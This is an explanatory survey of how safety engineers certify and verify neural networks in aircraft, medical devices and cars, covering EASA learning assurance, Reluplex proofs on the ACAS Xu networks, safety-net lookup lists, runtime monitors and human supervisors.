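Many pacemakers have long used a motion sensor to speed up the heart when the patient is active. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2012 recall of about 8,200 pacemakers that did not change their rate in response to activity.

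Adaptive deep brain stimulation, which the FDA approved for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, works on a similar principle. Medtronic's device sends pulses through electrodes deep in the brain and uses the same electrodes to measure a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as stiffness and slowness get worse. The device increases the stimulation if the rhythm rises above a threshold and reduces it if the rhythm falls. A clinician sets the thresholds and the minimum and maximum stimulation for each patient, and the device does not learn to change how it responds.

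Automated insulin delivery comes closer to learning. Patients wear these systems outside the body. A sensor measures glucose under the skin, and an algorithm adjusts a pump every few minutes. Some algorithms calculate the dose from how far glucose is from its target and how fast it is changing. Others use equations to predict glucose half an hour or more ahead. Several also update themselves. The Omnipod 5 revises its estimate of the patient's daily insulin needs, and the iLet starts with little more than the patient's weight and then adjusts its dosing using the data it collects.

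Engineers wrote the equations these pumps use, and each pump estimates a few of the numbers in them. These pumps are harder to check than a pacemaker with fixed timers, because a month after the clinic visit they may behave in ways the testers never saw. But each number has a known meaning, so engineers can restrict it to a range and test or analyse the pump across that range.

A neural network lacks this convenience because it may contain thousands of numbers that mean nothing individually. Researchers have begun to try neural networks for insulin dosing. In a trial that the University of Virginia reported in 2024, 15 adults used one trained to imitate an existing insulin algorithm, and it kept their glucose in the target range for about the same share of the time as the original did. Fifteen people are far too few to reveal a rare, dangerous dose. Standards for such products are only starting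 to appear. The first IEC documents on the safety of medical equipment and software that use AI were scheduled for 2026, twenty years after the first edition of IEC 62304.

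## Why learned software does not fit these checks

The standards for flight software and implants assume that people can write down what a program should do and then check the program against it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so there is much less to check it against. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint committee of that US standards body and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, compared the existing aviation standards with the way developers build such networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the committee concluded the traditional methods are not enough on their own.

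### A network that reads "No Entry" signs

Pilots can mistakenly turn a taxiing aircraft into a one-way taxiway or onto a service road. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that would warn them. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in the images, and conventional software decides whether to raise an alert. The full design can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert and assumes the pilots are watching for signs themselves. A missed sign therefore counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

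The system has about 1.2 seconds to spot the sign. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. The system has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres for spotting the sign. The network examines 12 images in those 1.2 seconds, and the conventional software confirms a sign if at least six of them contain one.

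### What there is to check

The confirmation rule is an ordinary requirement that a programmer can implement and a tester can test. The network's task is much harder to specify, because engineers can state the sign's colours and dimensions but can't list every pattern of pixels the sign might produce at dusk, in rain, at an angle or half covered in snow. "Pedestrian" is even harder to specify, because people vary in shape and may be pushing a bicycle or carrying a ladder. The labelled training images therefore take the place of the detailed requirement. A reviewer can read a page of requirements and notice a missing case, but is far less likely to notice what is missing from 100,000 photographs. This is a serious weakness, since the worst mistakes in conventional flight software have mostly been in the requirements.

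Tracing doesn't work either, because the code that runs a network is mostly short loops of multiplication and addition, and much the same code could read runway signs or sort photographs of cats. What the network does depends on its trained numbers, called weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement "red background". Reviewers also lose their way of finding behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose most training photographs of "No Entry" signs happened to include a row of red lights. The network might learn to look for the lights, pass every test at the same airports and then miss a sign at an airport without those lights.

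Code coverage, which aviation measures with MC/DC for its most critical software, is almost meaningless for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. One photograph of an empty taxiway might be enough, but that test would not show whether the network can find a sign.

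Testers of conventional software can also look up where its behaviour changes. If a rule applies above 60 knots, they test at 59, 60 and 61 and can be fairly confident about 80. They can't look up these boundaries for a network. Two images that look identical to a person may get different answers, and an image unlike anything in the training data may get a wrong answer with high confidence. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so the uncertainty is about which images the aircraft will encounter.

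Retraining makes these checks harder. When a programmer changes one line of conventional code, the tracing records show which requirements and tests the change affects. If engineers add photographs of snow and retrain the sign network, every weight may change. Suppose the old version missed 500 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses 400. The new version may have fixed 250 mistakes and introduced 150 others, some of them in clear weather. Because any earlier result may have changed, engineers have to repeat all the tests.

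Some networks avoid most of these problems because they have a complete specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) deals with networks that compress a huge table of collision-avoidance advice to fit in an aircraft computer's memory. The table contains the right answer for every combination of inputs on a fixed grid, so a computer can check the network against it entry by entry. No such table exists for recognizing runway signs or pedestrians. This suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of a complete specification, not the use of a neural network.

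### Twelve looks at the same sign

Conventional flight software is not assigned a failure rate, but Pai assigns one to the network because it will certainly make some mistakes and testers can estimate how often. Pai divides the permitted failures among the parts of the system and allows the network and its confirmation rule to miss a sign in at most one taxiing operation in 5,000.

The next step is to work out how good the network has to be on a single image. The system misses a sign if the network fails on seven or more of the 12 images. If it fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, then:

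P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The formula reaches one in 5,000 at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. The table compares the formula's results with those for the opposite extreme, in which the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none.

| Images missed | Signs missed if the errors are independent | Signs missed if the errors always come together |
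|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 50 |

The bottom row shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. Under that assumption, a network that misses the sign in one image out of 50 would miss only about one sign in a billion, because it processes 12 images of each sign. But if glare or snow hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next, a tenth of a second later. Twelve consecutive images processed by the same network have far more in common than the separately written programs that turned out to fail together.

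Pai accepts that the images are not independent. The calculation only sets the requirements, and engineers must then check the system on realistic image sequences. That is a reasonable way to choose a target, but a 10 per cent miss rate on single images is weak evidence that the system meets it. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss. That would be feasible only because the failure is minor. Pai also leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

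### Learning assurance

EASA has proposed replacing the checks that no longer work with learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough, including on new or disturbed inputs. EASA described part of the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable" (Aviation Today, 2021).

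Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers specify, train and test the network. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

Developers first describe the operating domain. For the sign reader, this would include the airports, lighting, weather, taxiing speeds and camera positions, and how often each combination occurs. The rest of the system has to keep images from outside the domain away from the network, or at least stop the aircraft from relying on the network's output for those images.

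The data must be complete, with every relevant condition included, and representative, with each condition appearing about as often as in real use. These two aims can conflict. If one approach in 1,000 takes place in snow, a representative set of 26,000 images contains about 26 with snow. A network could miss the sign in all 26, and its overall miss rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. A representative set gives an accurate average, but engineers also need extra images of rare conditions and a separate result for each of those conditions.

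Developers must test the network on images that played no part in its training, because it may have memorised the training images. If they divide a video's frames at random, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Dividing the data by airport would give a much better test of whether the network can read signs at an airport that wasn't in its training data.

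EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data. Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many test images this takes:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured error rate and the true one, and δ is the probability that the gap is larger. The sign network's measured miss rate must be at most 10 per cent, and the system can tolerate 12.4 per cent. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as ε and one in 1,000 as δ, which requires 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images.

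The inequality requires images sampled independently from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. If the 26,393 images came from about 2,200 approaches with 12 images each, they would provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. The bound also applies only to the average over the whole domain, so it could hold even if the network failed every time it snowed.

Robustness means that the network still works when its input is slightly wrong, for example because of a dirty lens, vibration or electronic noise. Machine learning researchers usually treat this separately from performance on new data. Pai argues that the two belong together in safety work, because if a network fails on a dirty lens, its developers left dirty lenses out of the operating domain. This view is useful because it makes someone responsible for anticipating such conditions, but it provides no method for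 identifying all of them. For small disturbances, mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling.

EASA also asks for explanations that suit whoever needs them. An engineer investigating a missed sign might use a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the network, while a pilot needs to know quickly why an alert has sounded. If developers can't explain the network fully, EASA expects extra safety measures.

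American and European regulators disagree about how much of this work should concern the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard the industry is writing concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little about measuring the finished one. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained network's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes, among other things, and to show that the network meets them. The FAA has a good point, since a careful process is useful evidence for conventional software partly because reviewers can also read the code, and they cannot read a network's weights in the same way.

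### From the training computer to the aircraft

A network that passes its tests on the developers' computers may behave differently on an aircraft. Aircraft processors are smaller, and engineers may store the weights as shorter numbers to save memory, which adds rounding errors. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to control this on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. The trained network must be more accurate than its specification requires, and the margin becomes an allowance for differences on the aircraft. For example, the weight network's average error was 0.053 on its output scale and its limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. Across seven other measures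 of accuracy, the smallest margin was 0.008.

Outputs differed by at most 0.0000007 in 4,288 test cases on a processor designed for embedded systems, using the same 32-bit numbers as in training. In trials on an ordinary server, the networks also passed with 16-bit whole numbers, where outputs differed by at most 0.0004, but failed with 12-bit numbers, where the difference reached 0.02. With 14 bits, the weight network passed and the load network failed, so developers have to check each network separately.

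This part of learning assurance most resembles conventional verification, because the trained network serves as a complete specification for the copy on the aircraft. Even so, Valot and colleagues had to rebuild the weight network by hand in another tool, because none of the code generators they considered for the exported network supported its main building block. They also measured the differences only on test cases, and they leave to future research a proof that no input could cause a larger one.

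### EASA's AI levels

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how the work is divided between the machine and people. The examples in the table apply these levels to the sign reader.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Counting signs in old recordings |
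| 1 | Assists a person | Warning the pilot about a sign |
| 2 | Works with a person and may act under their oversight | Braking while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Taxiing without a pilot |

These levels differ from the design assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system only gives advice, but bad advice can be very dangerous if pilots have come to depend on the system.

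On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

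EASA's guidance is ahead of its rules. On 3 June 2026 it published a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no human user present. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The earlier guidance concentrated on supervised learning from labelled examples, with training finished before the system enters service.

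### No agreed route to Levels A and B

The industry standard that would fill in the details, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still unpublished in early December 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The previous target was June 2026. A first ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Even if the standard meets its new date, companies will have to wait for the companion reports with supporting information and example applications, which EUROCAE expects in June 2027.

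The first edition will cover only supervised learning that ends before the network enters service, and only up to Level C, the level for software whose failure would be major. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA also said it would initially reject applications with learned components at those levels.

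Practical experience comes from the lower levels. For a trial with the FAA, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, chose a Level D function, a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the existing rules, including descriptions of its training data and operating domain. They did not relax the requirements because the network was only one part of a larger program. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that learned software can fit conventional assurance processes up to Level C in selected uses, including classifying runway signs. They write that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

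Driverless cars already rely on networks for tasks that aviation does not yet allow networks to do. Under the FAA's severity classes, killing a pedestrian would count as at least "hazardous". A network that a car relies on to detect pedestrians would therefore belong at Level B or above, unless its makers could show that something independent would catch its mistakes. Aviation loses little by restricting such networks, since airliners already fly very safely without them. Makers of driverless cars have no conventional program that can recognise pedestrians reliably enough, so they couldn't adopt the same limit and still have a product.

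### Medical devices and other machines

The counterpart for medical devices is ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the basic process of ISO 14971 and helps manufacturers look for hazards that come from learning, such as unrepresentative data, bias against some groups of patients, users who rely on the device too much, and devices that change as they keep learning.

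Suppose a defibrillator used a network to tell dangerous heart rhythms from harmless ones, and its developers had trained the network almost entirely on adults. A child's heart normally beats faster, so the network might classify a healthy rhythm as dangerous and trigger a painful shock. This would happen without any fault in the device, as with the car that misses a crouching child.

The medical approach has no equivalent of aviation's limit at Level C, so a manufacturer may use a network whose mistakes could kill if the benefit outweighs the risk. To show that it does, the manufacturer needs a credible estimate of how often the network will fail. Rare conditions and related images make this hard to estimate, as they do for the network that reads runway signs.

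The National Academies' 2025 report found similar difficulties across cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial robots. Machine learning developers usually try to improve average performance on a set of test data, while safety engineers worry about rare cases that barely affect the average. The report recommends research on better data, more rigorous testing, new safety standards and ways to learn from incidents in service. It also calls for engineers trained in both fields, since someone who knows only one may not notice that a network with an excellent average was trained on data that included no snow.

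## Proving limits on a neural network and guarding it with simpler software

Nobody can review a neural network's weights the way they review code, but a network is a mathematical formula, and for some networks a computer can prove that the formula never produces particular outputs. When engineers can't get such a proof, they can add simpler software that overrides the network when the machine is close to danger. Much of the work on proofs began with a set of small networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding.

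### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second.

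The developers' table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks needing less than three megabytes in total. Each covers one combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, so it handles only the other five inputs. The network scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

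Checking a network against each entry in the table misses the points between entries, where aircraft also fly and the network might give bad advice. The 1.5 million encounters that developers had already simulated also leave gaps, whereas a proof covers every point in a range.

### How a computer proves something about a network

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Engineers call this rule a ReLU and write it as max(0, x), where x is the sum.

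A toy network with two hidden units shows how a proof works. One unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's highest value is 1, so a quick estimate adds them to get a limit of 2. That limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The computer therefore splits the range into two cases, which together cover all of the infinitely many inputs. If x is zero or positive, the second unit gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

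Once the computer has determined which units output zero, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But 300 units that can each be on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex program avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the claim, temporarily letting some units violate their rule and then repairing them. Only after repairing a unit five times does it split that unit into separate on and off cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The claim is proved if the search runs out of cases without finding an input that breaks it. If the search does find one, engineers can study it.

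No known method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check but that finding one may take impossibly long. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check each condition:

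1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The results for n conditions add up to n only if all the conditions hold. A tool that could always determine quickly whether a network's output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This difficulty applies to the worst case, and many practical questions are far easier.

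### What Reluplex proved and where it found a violation

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks ought to have. The table gives five of them.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
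| Other aircraft close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear" a poor score even when the other aircraft is far away. A proof tool can show that a network violates a requirement, but people have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

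The violation in the last row was a real fault. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Any earlier proofs would not apply to the retrained network, and the proofs for the first row alone had taken more than four days of computing.

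### A correct warning can come too late

The third property is much weaker than a proof that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision. It covers two aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, flying towards each other at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move an aircraft about 22 feet (seven metres) sideways, so the two might collide even though the network's advice is right.

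To prove that two aircraft stay clear of each other, engineers also have to model how quickly one aircraft turns, what the other might do, and how each piece of advice affects the next. Katz and colleagues left this to later work. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this kind for simplified, open-source versions of the system. They also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance that found no existing tool could both settle every question and handle large problems.

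Many proofs about image networks cover a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if a given input changes by no more than a set amount. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each input value could alter the advice, but it found a change of up to 0.05 that did. The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. A proof of local robustness gives a lower limit on this radius, and a successful attack gives an upper limit.

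Attacks show why robustness matters. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a test in which changing an average of three pixels per image cut the accuracy of a network for reading traffic lights from 95 per cent to zero. But a network can be robust and still consistently mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the real goal is accurate perception, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang also regard robustness to small changes as too limited a guarantee.

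### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these tools have held an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and more than 3,600 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quick estimates with case splitting, as in the toy example, and runs many calculations at once on a graphics processor.

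ACAS Xu is now a standard benchmark for tools that verify neural networks. The tools get 116 seconds for each of its 186 questions, some of which originally took days to answer. Engineers can also follow an example in a commercial toolbox, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

What a tool can prove about a neural network depends on how wide a range of inputs the claim covers, as well as on the size of the network. Levy and Perl write that exact proof is infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That is too pessimistic as a general limit, since the competition includes an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, though some of the questions about that classifier involve changes to a single pixel.

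The results for whole images are discouraging. Ladner and colleagues report results from a competition benchmark that uses 32-by-32-pixel photographs and networks specially trained to make proofs easier. One network classified 84 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct for 66 per cent of the photographs if every pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right on 57 per cent and provably right under those changes on 35 per cent. A detector that was wrong on 43 per cent of photographs would be unusable in a car, however strong its guarantees.

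Other benchmarks also fall far short of what a car needs. One, for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 15 metres per second covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. The benchmark closest to a car's perception software is an object detector, but its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

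Verification tools can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some benchmarks include problems with known answers to catch faulty tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system, largely built vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. A regulator relying on such a tool would need evidence that its proofs are sound. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs.

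Sampling is an alternative when a network is too large for useful proofs. Levy and Perl report that their statistical method came within 1 per cent of exact calculations on the ACAS Xu networks, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. The method estimates how common bad answers are, so it cannot show that there are none.

### A list of the network's mistakes

Engineers can also accept that a network makes mistakes and store the right answers separately. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a study of such systems, which they call safety nets. They trained networks to imitate a table of collision-avoidance advice, compared every table entry with the network's answer, and saved the correct advice in a list wherever the two differed. In operation, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

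| System | Entries in the full table | Share the networks got right | Memory for networks and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 36 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Christensen and colleagues say the original table needs at least four gigabytes. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the network and list together would still match the table exactly. In the vertical system, the list already takes up 99 per cent of the memory.

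The guarantee covers only the situations in the table. In flight, the system rounds the real situation to the nearest entry. The horizontal table has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction, about nine degrees apart on average, so the rounding error can reach roughly 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that misplaces the other aircraft by nearly 800 feet. The study also used a simplified system in which both aircraft always fly horizontally at 200 feet per second. A table for the full ACAS Xu standard would have over a billion entries for each network instead of about 54,000, and Christensen and colleagues expect a production system to be considerably larger.

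### When the monitor has to brake

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and hands control to a simple, verified fallback when a safety limit is near. It doesn't need a table of right answers or a list of the network's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. An AI system can fly the aircraft any way within the block, because a conventional navigation system can detect when it nears the edge and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers have to verify only the navigation and guidance systems.

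For a road vehicle, the simplest fallback is braking, and the monitor has to start it early enough. Consider a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 6 metres per second squared, the distance it needs is:

15 × 0.3 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres

The monitor can leave the network in control until the obstacle is 23 metres away, but only if its measurements are perfect and it acts without delay. The table adds plausible errors one after another.

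| Assumption added | Distance at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3 m |
| The obstacle may be 1 m closer than measured | 24.3 m |
| The vehicle may be going 0.5 m/s faster than measured | 25.7 m |
| The monitor checks only ten times a second | 27.2 m |
| The road may be wet, with braking of only 4 m/s² | 37.2 m |

The sensor errors add little more than two metres, while the wet road adds ten. A monitor that can't detect whether the road is wet must be set for a wet road, so it will brake earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry. It also has to detect how the obstacle is moving. Drivers often follow 25 metres behind another car, which is safe because that car is moving too. A monitor that treated the car in front as stationary would keep braking in normal traffic.

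Engineers have to check the fallback as carefully as the monitor. Some Accolade pacemakers harmed patients by switching to their protective mode, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Handing control to a person also has problems.

### Trusting the AI little, or assuring it directly

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to systems that contain AI. In the dependability approach, engineers place as little trust as possible in the AI and rely on guards that they understand almost completely. In the trustworthiness approach, engineers try to gain confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Runtime monitors belong mainly to the first approach, and proofs about networks and EASA's learning assurance belong mainly to the second. Many systems combine the two. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to stay close to the dependability approach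 because nobody understands a large network well enough to give it the kind of assurance that flight software gets.

The main objection is that a guard may itself need AI to detect what is around it. The guard that keeps the aircraft inside its block of airspace needs only the aircraft's position, which conventional instruments can measure. A car's guard also needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets them from the same perception network as the rest of the car, it can correctly verify that a planned path avoids every pedestrian the network detected and still let the car hit one the network missed.

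A guard could instead use radar and simple software to brake for any solid object ahead, roughly as automatic emergency braking does in ordinary cars. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which such systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a classification of human drivers' crashes with 37 categories, many of which forward braking would not prevent.

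The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows how hard the guard's task is. An Uber test car's radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle again, a bicycle, "unknown" and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. By the braking formula, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 39 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just under two seconds at that speed, so there was time to brake without classifying her. However, a guard that braked for every unidentified object near the road would also stop for people waiting at the kerb. To distinguish them from people who are crossing, the guard has to predict movement, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

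Sometimes engineers can change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception. This makes sense for an airport or a factory, but not for a taxi that has to use ordinary streets.

### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

If the guard has to use AI, a designer can expect two different networks to rarely miss the same pedestrian only if the networks fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 conventional programs and found that they did not fail independently.

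Students at two American universities separately wrote the programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming target, and it had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. In the million test runs that followed, six programs never failed, and even the worst failed only about 1 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On a couple of the 1,255, eight programs failed.

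The students worked independently, yet some made the same mistake and others made different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, such as the geometry of three points lying in a line. Critics objected that students are not professional programmers. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes but still be more likely to make them in the difficult parts.

Several networks trained alike will probably share even more failures than those programs. They may learn from the same photographs, with the same labels and the same gaps. Starting training from different random weights may change how they classify borderline images, but it can't add examples of a kind of pedestrian missing from the data. Suppose each of three networks misses one pedestrian in 100. If their failures were independent, all three would miss the same one pedestrian in a million. If half of each network's misses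 come from dark, rainy scenes where all three fail, they will all miss about one pedestrian in 200, which is 5,000 times as many.

Different types of sensor are more likely to fail in different conditions, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. But the Uber car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its software combined their results badly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object that no practical test can show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

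They therefore propose using diverse AI for a more modest purpose, modelled on nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits if the first fails to, and a separate, highly assured system shuts it down if both fail. In a car, a second AI system could detect an unidentified object early and change lanes, leaving emergency braking to a simple, conventional backup. If the second system prevented nine out of ten emergency stops, a car that would have braked hard once a day would do so once every ten days. Engineers could measure that improvement within a few months, without assuming that the two AI systems fail independently. But the car's safety would still depend on the conventional backup, which has to detect the danger without AI.

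## Relying on a person to take over

When engineers can't build a guard that detects danger without AI, they often make a person the backup. How much that person can help depends first on how much time they have. An airliner that loses its autopilot at 35,000 feet is minutes from the ground, and its pilots have years of training, whereas a driver supervising a car may have two or three seconds to react.

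A pacemaker patient has no controls and usually can't tell what the device is doing. A patient whose ventricles start to quiver loses consciousness within seconds, so an implanted defibrillator has to recognise the rhythm and deliver the shock by itself. Doctors can reprogram an implant, but they usually see its data long after the event, at a check-up or through a home monitor. Implant makers therefore have to design as though nobody will step in. Insulin pumps are a partial exception, since a wearer who is awake can check the glucose reading and disconnect the pump. Makers of cars and aircraft can rely on a person to take over, but they sometimes expect more than a person can do.

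### A better machine gets a worse supervisor

People who supervise a machine that seldom fails tend to monitor it poorly, a problem called automation complacency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US investigators' report on the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are also worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

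In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of them.

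Any safety calculation that includes a supervisor should allow for the supervisor catching a smaller share of mistakes as they become rarer. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine out of ten, leaving one uncaught mistake per 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the car 100 times better, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only two out of ten. That leaves one uncaught mistake per 125,000 hours. The car and supervisor together are safer than before, but a safety case that still assumed nine out of ten would estimate one per million hours, understating the rate of uncaught mistakes by a factor of eight.

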